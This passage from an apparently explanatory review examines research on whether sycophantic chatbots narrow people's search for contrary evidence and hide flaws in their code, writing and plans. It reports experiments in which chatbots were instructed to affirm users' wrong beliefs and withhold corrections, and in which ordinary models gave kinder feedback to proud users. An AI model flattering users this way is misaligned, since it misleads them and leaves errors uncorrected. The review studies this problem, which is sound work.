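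It is less plausible for a quarrel, where the chatbot has only the user's account and no expert opinion exists on what her brother meant. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are also less reassuring here, because the reduction in polarisation on their moral tasks was small enough to be due to chance. A more direct test would ask people with real conflicts how far they think they are in the right, randomly assign them an ordinary chatbot, a sycophantic one or none, and then ask them again.

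## Does agreement reduce the search for contrary evidence?

A person who consults an agreeing AI can miss contrary evidence in two ways. The AI may leave it out of the reply, or the person may stop looking for it once the AI has agreed. The first happens if the furniture manager's tool never mentions the contract that ends in June. The second happens if the tool mentions the contract but calls the plan sound, and she then decides not to phone the competitor who closed a second warehouse. A more balanced reply would fix the omission, but she might still not phone the competitor.

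Most experiments address what happens when an AI withholds contrary evidence, rather than whether its agreement makes people search less for that evidence. Batista and Griffiths had an AI supply examples that fit people's guesses, and gave people no way to find their own. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the opposing points their chatbots raised, but did not measure whether people looked for others. Yet the harm from withholding depends on whether people keep looking elsewhere.

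### Two predictions about what follows a yes

People may stop searching once an AI agrees with them because the question feels settled. Looking further takes time, and the surer a manager is of her plan, the less likely one more phone call is to change her decision. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who gets a better AI stops checking applications for the same reason. If so, people will consult fewer sources of every kind after an AI agrees with them, including those that might have proved them wrong.

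Support for a view may instead make people more willing to consider contrary evidence. In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger argued that conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable, so people who have committed to a view seek information that supports it and avoid information that challenges it. By this reasoning, someone whose view has just received support should have less discomfort to avoid.

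In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009), Hart, Albarracín and colleagues combined results from 300 groups of people in studies of selective exposure. In a typical study, people take a position and then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support their position. On average, they preferred supporting information by 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.34 to 0.39). Hart and colleagues translate this as being almost twice as likely to choose supporting information as opposing information.

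The preference was 0.16 in the 19 groups that had received support for their view before choosing, compared with 0.38 in the 257 groups that had received neither support nor a challenge. Hart and colleagues count this as evidence that support reduces defensiveness. However, the difference was statistically significant when they assumed the same true effect in every study, but not when they allowed the effect to vary between studies, as the results suggest it does.

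The studies also differed in their topics, participants and methods, which could explain the gap. A fairer comparison uses only studies that experimentally varied support or challenge. In those studies, the preference was 0.16 after support and 0.15 with neither, so the apparent benefit of support disappeared. The preference was also no higher in groups that had been challenged (0.27) than in groups that had faced neither support nor challenge (0.38), although a challenge should have made people more defensive.

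Experiments have had conflicting results. In one that Dieter Frey published in 1981, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract and then read supporting information, opposing information, both or neither. Those who had read supporting information then slightly preferred opposing information (−0.23 and −0.04 in two versions of the task), while those who had read nothing preferred supporting information (0.40 and 0.91). In another of his experiments, published in 1982, the preference for supporting information was stronger after support (0.74 to 1.26) than after a challenge (−0.72 to 0.72).

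Even the result about the store manager has a simpler explanation than reduced defensiveness. People who have just read the case for their decision may want to see the other side because it is new to them. If so, an AI that gives the manager three reasons for her warehouse could make her curious about the reasons against it, but praise without reasons would not.

People can also show a weaker preference for supporting information and still see less contrary evidence, because they may read less overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manager opens ten articles after a neutral reply, seven for expansion and three against. After an agreeing reply she opens four, two on each side. Her reading is more balanced, but she has seen less evidence against her plan. Support could therefore both weaken the preference and make people stop searching sooner. The studies that Hart and colleagues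 combined can't show whether people stop sooner, because they measured which side people preferred.

How people planned to use the information made a larger difference. When opposing information was more useful for the task, for example because participants expected to debate the issue, they preferred it by 0.39 standard deviations. A manager who has to defend her plan to a sceptical board next week may therefore look for objections whether or not her AI tool agrees with her. Hart and colleagues also found that more confident people had a weaker preference for supporting information, so becoming more confident doesn't necessarily make someone's reading more one-sided.

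Self-affirmation theory, which Claude Steele proposed in 1988, holds that people resist threatening information partly to protect their sense of being good and competent. Experimenters typically ask people to write about a value that matters to them, such as family, before showing them unwelcome information, such as evidence that a habit of theirs is unhealthy. Some of these experiments find that people then accept the information more readily. The value they write about is usually unrelated to the belief being challenged. An AI that praises the manager's care for her staff is doing something similar. If it instead calls her warehouse plan sound, it supports the belief itself, and the theory gives much less reason to expect that to make her more open to contrary evidence.

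Threat may also lead people to seek reassurance more than agreement. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, people who were told their health might be at risk tended to choose reassuring information, perhaps even when it conflicted with their own opinion. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative. If they are right, a worried patient might avoid bad news whether or not a chatbot has agreed with her.

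### One-sided questions without any agreement

People often search in a one-sided way before anyone has agreed with them. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, petrol prices and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged that 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). Among 713 other people, who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, the correlation was 0.34.

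Few people said they were trying to confirm what they believed (8% in the study of food and drink). This fits the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described. Someone who suspects that coffee is good for her searches for "coffee health benefits" because that is the idea on her mind, and gets a page of results about benefits.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people one-sided search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". After searching Google with these terms, the two groups held different beliefs on all six topics, with gaps from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a similar study with 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

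These gaps overstate what happens when people write their own search terms, most of which don't lean either way. In another study, closer to ordinary searching, half of the 751 participants looked up caffeine using their own terms, and the rest had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones a little less strongly in the second group (a coefficient of 0.55, against 0.64). The difference was significant, but earlier beliefs still had a strong influence after a balanced search, so the wording of the search explains only a small part of why people kept their views.

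Leung and Urminsky asked about half of 130 people to run a second search on caffeine. Those people's final beliefs were at least as closely tied to their initial beliefs as they were for people who searched only once. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from searching again. Still, it suggests that counting searches is a poor way to measure how much people look for contrary evidence, because a second search may repeat the slant of the first. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search worked better, roughly halving the gap between people assigned to look up benefits and people assigned to look up risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

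Two of the studies used chatbots. In the first, 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to one-sided queries (the model was GPT-3.5, now obsolete). Although the answers briefly acknowledged the other side, people who read opposite answers still ended up about half a standard deviation apart on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy.

In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot their own question about how age affects mental abilities. Leung and Urminsky had instructed one version to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and another to cover several perspectives and the pros and cons. Both versions gave answers of about 250 words. People who received the broader answer then had a more positive view of ageing and mental ability than those who received the narrower one, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and rated the answer just as useful and relevant. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it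 doesn't show whether the broader answer moved people's views closer to the truth.

A search tool can also broaden the question. Leung and Urminsky found that an early version of Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4 turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. It did not do this consistently, and one-sided questions about caffeine still led people to different beliefs. Judging by Botas and colleagues' benchmark, the wording of a request probably still matters with newer models.

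None of these people had heard an AI agree with them before they searched, so their one-sided questions are the baseline for measuring any effect of agreement. Such questions also make it harder to tell whether a chatbot withheld contrary evidence or the user failed to search for it, because a chatbot that answers exactly the question it gets will omit whatever the user didn't think to ask about.

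### What people ask after an AI takes their side

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, come closest to measuring search after agreement. They asked people in the United States to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay on it. Everyone had to make at least three queries. For each person, the researchers calculated how one-sided the queries were:

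one-sidedness = share of queries that fit the person's view − share that go against it

Someone who makes five queries, three that fit her view and two that go against it, scores 20%.

Their first experiment compared an ordinary search engine with a neutral chatbot based on GPT-4, using 115 people. Both tools drew on the same 47 documents, with roughly equal numbers on each side. The one-sidedness of people's queries was about 1% with the search engine and 15% to 16% with the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot linked to its sources. People may still have been equally selective with both tools, but at different stages. Search engine users also chose which results to open, and on average they opened 4.48 articles on their own side and 3.28 on the other. Leaving out neutral articles, that is a surplus of about 15%, close to the figure for chatbot users' queries.

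For the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues built chatbots that drew only on neutral documents and documents supporting one side, and instructed them to favour that side. Of the 148 new participants, 73 used a chatbot that supported their view and 75 used one that opposed it. The researchers compared both groups with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
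|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of queries | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Queries per person | 3.65 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Change of attitude towards own side (six-point scale) | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Surplus of essay sentences on own side | 52% | 35% | 16% |

With the agreeing chatbot, people made on average roughly one and a half more queries for their own side than against it. In the opposing and neutral groups, the difference was about half a query. This gap is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with the neutral group is less reliable because that group took part in an earlier experiment, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the agreeing and opposing chatbots. People made their first query before the chatbot had replied, so their later queries were probably more one-sided than the average.

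Neither psychological prediction fits these results well. If agreement had made people less defensive, those with the agreeing chatbot should have asked more about the other side, but they asked less. Opposition should have made people more defensive, but queries were no more one-sided with the opposing chatbot than with the neutral one. The number of queries did not differ significantly between chatbots, so there is no sign that agreement ended the search either. This evidence is weak, though, because three queries were compulsory and participants made fewer than one extra on average, which left little room for agreement to reduce the total.

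People seem to have kept searching in the direction the chatbot had taken. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may speak more freely in favour of their own view to a partner who shares it, or adapt to the way the partner talks. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration authorities. This participant seems to have been accepting an offer. If many queries were like this, the chatbot's choice of material steered the search, and people were following up what the chatbot had shown them more than they were avoiding the other side.

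When a chatbot presents only supporting facts, it can be hard to tell whether users stopped looking for contrary evidence or the chatbot withheld it. The supporting facts give users supporting topics to ask about next, and those queries bring more supporting facts. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of agreement, because the agreeing chatbot differed from the others in both its stance and its documents. To separate them, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only whether the chatbot says the user is right.

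Participants may not have noticed the agreeing chatbot's slant. They rated it as only slightly more biased towards their view than the neutral one (3.28 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance. They did see the opposing chatbot as biased. People who think they have used a balanced source have little reason to look for another. However, the attitudes of those who used the agreeing chatbot changed only a little, and the change was only marginally different from that of the neutral group (p = 0.053).

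### Later evidence on how much people search

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments found on this subject measured how often people ask follow-up questions, open sources or request counterarguments after an AI agrees with them, although such an experiment may exist. The newer studies that count searches compare chatbots with search engines, so they can show whether using a chatbot reduces searching, but they can't isolate the effect of agreement.

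*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes several studies of how people search with chatbots. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) asked people to find the best of several options with either Google or ChatGPT, and let them visit other websites. ChatGPT users visited fewer sites but did no worse at the task. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found that people needed fewer queries with a chatbot. Liang and colleagues (2025) compared Bing Chat and Bing Search over 24 tasks and found no difference in performance, but people who used the chat clicked less, finished sooner and felt more successful.

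That last result is close to the prediction that people stop searching when a question feels settled, because a fluent answer made people feel more successful than their results justified. The answer didn't have to agree with them to have this effect, which fits the view that deferring to any answer causes the harm. But searching less did people no harm in these tasks. The sources they didn't see would matter more if the first answer were wrong or one-sided, as it was for Sharma and colleagues' participants.

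Chatbots may also narrow what people find when they have no belief to defend. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked through a catalogue of live events. Those with an AI chat saw a narrower part of the catalogue and asked more often for events that it didn't contain. The paper attributes this to people basing their queries on what they expect to find, which the results then reflect. This resembles what Leung and Urminsky found, although a missed event listing is not contrary evidence.

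*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined health questions from real conversations with chatbots, including leading questions, which invite the chatbot to confirm a treatment the user already has in mind. Users often asked these after they had already asked about treatments. For example, a patient might first ask what helps with migraine and later ask whether a particular drug is right for her. Some of these questions are harmless, because the drug may well be appropriate. The order of the questions can't show whether the chatbot's earlier answers made her more certain or whether she had the drug in mind from the start.

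## Does agreement hide the weak points in people's own work?

An agreeing AI suppresses discovery if people who consult it find fewer flaws in their own plan, code or argument than people who work alone or with a neutral AI. These two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that independent reviewers find ten flaws in the furniture manager's warehouse plan. She would find four of them alone. With a neutral tool, she finds the same four and the tool points out four more. An agreeing tool calls the plan sound, so she stops early after finding three flaws herself, and the tool points out only two others. Her total of five is lower than the eight she gets with the neutral tool but higher than the four she finds alone, even though she searched less carefully.

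A flaw can survive in someone's plan because the AI tool never mentioned it or because the person ignored the tool's warning. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they count only the flaws left in the final plan. They would also need to record which flaws the tool raised, which ones the person found without it and which ones the person corrected.

### Debugging with an agreeing chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports a closely related experiment with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two short programs that learn from past examples, one to predict whether a person had a high income and the other to predict whether a wine was high quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. In the wine program, for example, one measurement was on a scale about a million times larger than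 another.

Each student used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one program and a low-sycophancy one for the other, with the order and pairing balanced across students. They first studied the code and wrote down what they thought was wrong with it, then rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (confident it is false) to 100 (confident it is true). After working with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes, they rated the statements again, assessed the chatbot and gave an interview. Bo and colleagues encouraged them to start from their own hypotheses because, in pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved much the same when people simply asked what was wrong with the code.

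| | High sycophancy | Low sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement that students achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of the work spent acting on bad advice | 47.4% | 3% |
| Confidence in beliefs that were wrong at the start | No significant change | Moved towards the truth |
| Confidence in beliefs that were right at the start | No significant change | No significant change |

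Improvement here means a higher F1 score, which combines the share of high earners (or good wines) that a program finds with the share of its picks that are correct. On the scale used, 0% is the original program's score and 100% is the score with all the errors fixed. The chatbots differed by about 45 percentage points, and the reported test implies a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 72. The effect is probably real, but 24 students are too few to establish how large it is.

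Students asked questions based on misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots and relied on the two about equally, but the answers they got differed. When students relied on the high-sycophancy chatbot's answers, they usually put a wrong idea into their code.

The paper's phrase "reinforce misconceptions" overstates the change in beliefs. Students who used the high-sycophancy chatbot kept their wrong beliefs but did not, on average, become significantly surer of them. The other chatbot corrected some wrong beliefs, but the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two. Counting both confidence and correctness, Bo and colleagues estimate that sycophancy lowered students' scores by about 22 points on the scale from −100 to 100, but that frequent use of chatbots offset about 17 of those points. The 17-point estimate is uncertain because it is only about twice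 its standard error.

### One wrong belief and two chatbots

Overfitting, which means memorising training examples and then doing badly on new ones, was one of the four planted errors. One student doubted that the income program was overfitting, since the data had "only six features", such as a person's occupation. But the program could fit its training data very closely even with six features, because it placed no limit on the complexity of its decision rules. Setting a limit would have reduced the overfitting.

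Neither chatbot answered such a message directly. Another AI model, which had the list of planted errors, first wrote a note on what the student believed and had misunderstood. A sample note in the paper describes this same belief and explains that a complex model can overfit even with few features and more than 23,000 examples. The two chatbots received the same kind of note but handled it differently:

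- **Low sycophancy.** This student was using the low-sycophancy chatbot, which corrected the belief directly and suggested changes to the code. The student dismissed the correction, made none of the changes, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had said overfitting was a problem.
- **High sycophancy.** This chatbot's instructions were to affirm the student's belief, suggest solutions that fit it and give no hint that it was mistaken. A student with the same belief would have learned nothing about overfitting from the reply.

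The flaw would probably have stayed in the code either way, since the student ignored it even after hearing about it from the low-sycophancy chatbot. An ignored flaw is therefore not in itself a sign that agreement has done harm. But with the high-sycophancy chatbot, the student would have had to find the flaw alone.

Another student brought a mistaken idea about the wine program to the high-sycophancy chatbot and received code unrelated to the real errors. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more messages trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. That remark fits the view that deference does the harm, which the experiment can't rule out. When the researchers tested both chatbots on mistaken questions, an AI judge rated the low-sycophancy chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time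 and the high-sycophancy chatbot's answer more accurate 23% of the time. Students with the high-sycophancy chatbot therefore received worse advice as well as more agreement.

### Few students noticed the difference

Students rated both chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Their ratings of how much each chatbot had increased their confidence in their ideas did not differ significantly either. They rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and they felt more engaged and thought the program had improved more when using it. So they had some sense of which session had gone better, but mostly did not connect this to how much the chatbot agreed with them.

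In the interviews, only seven of the 24 participants described a difference related to sycophancy. Five others noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed none. Some blamed themselves, including one student who had done worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot and attributed this to asking it uninformed questions. People who blame their own questions have no reason to distrust the chatbot's answers. However, fifteen minutes with each chatbot may have been too short for participants to recognise the sycophancy.

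### Did agreement suppress anything?

The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much the students would have improved the programs alone. The average gain with the high-sycophancy chatbot was not significantly different from zero, but novices working alone for 15 minutes might not have improved the programs either. The results vary so widely around that average that some students must have made their program worse, though novices can also do that without AI.

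Bo and colleagues' experiment had no neutral chatbot. The low-sycophancy one received a note on each student's misconceptions from a model that had the answers, so it was more like a tutor than an ordinary chatbot. The high-sycophancy one was instructed never to offer another perspective, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot still argued against the user's leaning in almost a quarter of its points. Bo and colleagues accept that their two chatbots may exaggerate the effect. Their experiment also measured the program's performance rather than the number of errors students found. The students had not written the code, so the only thing of their own that they brought to the task was a guess about its errors.

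Even so, this is good evidence that novices who state a wrong guess do much worse with a chatbot that supports it than with one that corrects it. It fits Batista and Griffiths's number game, where people rarely discovered their guess was wrong when the AI's examples matched it. In both cases, people had little access to the missing information except through the AI.

### Counting flaws after an AI review

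Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, counted flaws, but their AI was not given a reviewer's opinion that it could agree with. They planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to faulty logic, across 12 small programs. Then 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (then GPT-4), and some from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

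Developers who started from ChatGPT's code review kept an average of 89% of the issues it had raised. They concentrated on the lines of code it had pointed to, while those who worked alone commented on a wide variety of places. Those given the review reported more minor issues, but not a greater number of serious ones. They also saved no time and were no more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites this result as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

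An AI can therefore narrow where experienced people look even when it criticises the work. This makes it harder to test whether agreement itself hides flaws. If the manager overlooks the big contract that ends in June after a tool approves her plan, she might also have overlooked it if the tool had criticised only the lease. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would have to compare an approving reply with a critical one that omits the same flaws. The narrowing also didn't measurably reduce the number of serious flaws found in this experiment, as developers with ChatGPT's review found about as many as those without it. But with about 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction.

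### Managers who forecast a share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a Harvard Business Review experiment that seems to show similar harm among experienced people. More than 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's rising share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult ChatGPT alone or to talk in small groups without it, and then everyone revised their forecast.

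Managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, and the colleague group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. That measure is weak, because someone who copies a precise figure from a chatbot may not be any surer of it.

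The lack of doubting colleagues could explain why the ChatGPT group didn't lower its forecasts, but not why it raised them by $5.11. Either ChatGPT's answers or a second look at the chart probably pushed them up. A group that revised its forecasts without ChatGPT or colleagues would have separated these two causes, but Çelebi describes no such group.

There is little reason to think agreement caused the rise. Çelebi doesn't say whether managers told ChatGPT their first forecasts, and the experiment didn't compare an agreeing version of ChatGPT with a neutral one. Agreement should also have raised optimists' forecasts and lowered pessimists', which an average can't show. Çelebi lists five causes, including ChatGPT's tendency to extend past trends and the authority of its detailed answers, but agreement with the user isn't one of them.

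Other research supports the trend explanation. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models gave too much weight to recent performance and made forecasts that were optimistic compared with both past and later returns. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, changing the prompt reduced this bias only modestly. A model with this bias would probably have raised the managers' forecasts whatever they believed beforehand.

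The accuracy result is also fragile. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month, so the comparison between groups depended on a single price. If the shares had risen sharply, the optimistic group might have been more accurate.

### Feedback on people's own writing

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested AI agreement with people's own work. In the study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got at least two rounds of AI feedback on each draft and then revised it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. All four could comment on a draft but not rewrite it.

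People who used the objective version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version and 9 for each of the other two. Only the gap between the objective and mildly sycophantic versions was clearly significant. The quality of the final emails, as graded by an AI, did not differ significantly between the groups. On a scale from 0 to 5, scores rose by an average of 0.30 points, and after adjustment the four groups finished within 0.05 points of each other.

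This is weak evidence against suppression. Given the margin of error, the objective version could have improved the emails by up to 0.18 points more than the ordinary one, over half of the average gain. Short complaint emails may also contain few serious flaws to hide. Naveed and Fain didn't count flaws, so the extra words could be corrections that the other groups missed or padding.

They also tested how each version responded when a user said they had written or liked a piece of work. An AI judge compared feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without such a statement, leaving out ties. If the statement made no difference, the feedback would be more positive with it in 50% of comparisons. The ordinary version's feedback was more positive in 80% of comparisons when users said they wrote the work and 95% when they said they really liked it. For the objective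 version, the figures were 64% and 65%. People who show pride in a draft therefore probably get kinder feedback from an ordinary chatbot, although that feedback could still mention every flaw.

However, people may not choose the more critical version. In a separate experiment, 200 other people discussed policy and rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. The students in Bo and colleagues' study had shown no such preference.

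AI feedback can also help people improve their work when it follows an outside standard. In a randomised trial with 354 students, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) compared essay feedback that teaching assistants prepared with and without AI suggestions. Students revised their essays better when the teaching assistants had AI suggestions to work from. The suggestions covered every item in a detailed marking scheme, and the teaching assistants could edit them, so a student's own opinion of the essay probably had little influence on the feedback.

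Outside technical tasks done by novices, the evidence that agreement hides weak points in people's own work is mostly indirect. The closest evidence is about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, fewer people apologised or admitted fault after an AI took their side, but the comparison was with an AI that condemned them. None of these experiments compared how many flaws people found in their own business plans or research ideas when they used an agreeing AI and when they used a neutral one.

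The effect probably depends on whether people can find the flaw without help. One student in Bo and colleagues' study said that people who know a field can easily spot wrong information in it, but reported being unable to do so in this task. The furniture manager knows her customers and may well remember the June contract regardless of the tool's answer. She is more likely to miss an unusual repair clause in the lease, because she may not know that such clauses exist.

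## How uncertain and overconfident people differ

A person can be both uncertain and overconfident, because uncertainty depends only on how sure people say they are, while overconfidence also depends on how often they are right. For example, someone who is 60% sure of her answers and right 40% of the time has low confidence, but it is 20 points higher than her accuracy.

People can feel doubt but not overconfidence. The furniture manager knows whether she has doubts about her warehouse, but to learn whether she is overconfident, she would need a record of how sure she was of earlier plans and how those plans turned out. Most research on this subject measures only confidence, or how expert people believe they are, so its findings about people who feel sure include some whose confidence is justified.

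### Doubt makes people look further

People usually search more when they are less sure. They are also wrong more often then, so the difficulty of the question could explain the extra searching. In 2018, psychologists separated confidence from difficulty by asking people to judge displays on a screen, some with weak evidence and others with variable evidence. The psychologists matched the two kinds for difficulty, but people felt less confident when the evidence varied. When 20 participants could ask for more information before answering, they did so more often for the variable displays. A repeat of the experiment with 50 people had the same result. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, which used coloured displays, confidence predicted how often people asked to see the evidence again, even in a statistical model that accounted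 for their accuracy and speed.

People look for more information when they feel unsure, even when their doubt is a poor sign that they are wrong. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes an experiment in which French participants judged whether news headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, but when they could pay a small fee to find out whether a headline was true, they chose to do so more often if they were less confident.

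Doctors may also be both uncertain and overconfident. *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which 118 physicians diagnosed four written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis. They got 55.3% of the two easier cases right and 5.8% of the two harder ones, according to *Study: Physician Confidence Not Linked to Diagnostic Accuracy* (Becker's Hospital Review). Their average confidence fell much less, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 6.4 out of 10 means about 64% sure, their confidence on the harder cases exceeded their accuracy by nearly 60 percentage points.

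The more confident physicians in this experiment asked for fewer additional tests. They asked for more reference materials on harder cases, so they seem to have noticed the difficulty to some extent. The experiment can't show whether more tests would have led them to the right diagnosis. But if doctors look further only when they feel unsure, a 0.8-point drop in confidence is a weak signal for cases they get wrong 94% of the time.

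### Overconfidence after five minutes of reading

Systematic overconfidence might make people search too little for information, and underconfidence might make them search too much. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* raises both possibilities but finds little direct evidence on either. Hong, Son and Kim (2026) provide some in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, where they measured overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy and then recorded whether people asked for more information.

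The participants were 86 students at an American college, who diagnosed invented patients from a few symptoms. A third of the students had no medical information. Another third studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and the rest could consult the same sheet throughout. In the first half of the session, everyone saw three sets of symptoms for each patient. In the second half, students saw the first set and could then stop or ask for more. The table shows the results from the second half.

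| | No sheet | Sheet for five minutes | Sheet throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence after the first symptoms | 16 points | 28 points | 12 points |
| Asked for more after the first symptoms | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for more after the second symptoms | 45% | 33% | 61% |

Students who had read the sheet for five minutes were the most overconfident and asked for the least. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups in this half, so these students were probably more overconfident mainly because they felt surer. Hong and colleagues compare the sheet to a short online article that leaves people feeling informed. A brief answer from a chatbot might have a similar effect, although nobody in this experiment used one.

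These results compare groups, so they don't show that the most overconfident students within each group searched the least. Hong and colleagues also registered their hypotheses only after collecting and analysing the data. Stopping early did no visible harm. Seeing the skipped symptoms would probably have done little to correct the overconfident group's diagnoses, because even in the first half, when everyone saw all the symptoms, accuracy did not improve significantly from one set to the next.

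*Thinking without knowing* cites similar research on consumers, in which people who believed they knew more about buying a home were less likely to use an educational website on the subject, and spent less time on it if they did. Some of them may really have known more, in which case skipping the website was sensible. Identifying which of them were overconfident would require measuring what they knew.

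### People who don't act on their doubts

Low confidence is useful only if people respond to it. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this response in 370 American adults and then in another 364. Participants judged which of two flickering boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence. They could then give up 5 or 20 points for a clearer look before their final answer, which earned 100 points if it was right.

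Suppose a clearer look would make anyone right 90% of the time. A person with a 60% chance of being right would gain 30 points on average from it, so she should pay either price. A person with an 88% chance would gain only 2 points and should pay neither. Participants generally followed this logic, buying fewer looks when they were more confident and when the price was higher.

People who scored high on dogmatism, the tendency to hold beliefs rigidly, bought fewer looks. They were no more confident than other people at first and no less accurate, so overconfidence doesn't explain why they bought fewer. The difference appeared mainly when they were unsure. They acted less on their doubts, and they finished with less accurate answers and less money. The relationship was weak, and differences in searching accounted for only about 1% of the variation in dogmatism. However, it appeared in both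 samples, and *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* also found that more dogmatic people searched less.

In this task, the clearer look always helped, and participants knew it would. Schulz and colleagues point out that staying with a first judgement can be reasonable when further information may be unreliable. If an unsure manager asks an agreeable AI tool about her warehouse again, it will probably agree again, which doesn't give her a clearer look. Her doubts will help only if they lead her to other sources, such as the competitor who closed a second warehouse.

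### Searching less and searching one-sidedly

Hart and colleagues found that more confident people had a weaker preference for supporting information. This finding and the idea that confidence is bad for searching can both be true, because the preference concerns which side people read, while the experiments on doubt measured how much they read. A confident manager may read only a few articles about her plan but not mind if some are critical, while a manager with doubts may read for hours, mostly looking for someone who will tell her the plan is sound.

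It isn't clear which manager would come across more contrary evidence. The unsure one could easily see more of it because she reads more, but she could also come away with a more one-sided picture because most of what she read supported the plan. An agreeing AI suits her search for reassurance particularly well, as it can give her as many reasons for the warehouse as she asks for. This point about AI is an inference, since the studies in Hart and colleagues' review looked at ordinary reading material. The link with confidence also comes largely from comparing studies that differed in other ways.

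People may favour their own side for reasons besides self-defence. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes tests for confirmation bias in simple perceptual tasks, where people have no political or personal reason to defend an answer. If the bias appears there too, reassuring the unsure manager might not be enough to make her search more balanced.

### How confident people weigh contrary evidence

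Confident people should change their minds less often than uncertain people, even if both weigh the evidence perfectly. For example, the letter from the manager's biggest customer has a likelihood ratio of 4 against her plan. If she was 60% confident, she should drop to 27% and abandon the plan. If she was 95% confident, she should drop only to 83% and may reasonably go ahead. Someone who saw only her decision couldn't tell whether she had considered the letter or ignored it.

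Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, looked for this kind of neglect in people's brain activity using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields the brain produces. The journal column *Pandora's Box* describes what appears to be the same experiment. People decided whether dots on a screen were moving left or right and rated their confidence. They then saw a clearer version of the dots and could change their answer.

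After a confident decision, participants' brains processed evidence for their choice more strongly, while the processing of evidence against it was "abolished", in the researchers' word. The same evidence should shift the odds by the same factor whether a person is confident or not, so a reasonable reluctance to give up a well-supported view doesn't fully explain this result. However, "abolished" describes a brain measure, and failing to detect a signal doesn't prove that there was none. People looking at dots also can't return to the evidence the next day, as the manager can by rereading the letter.

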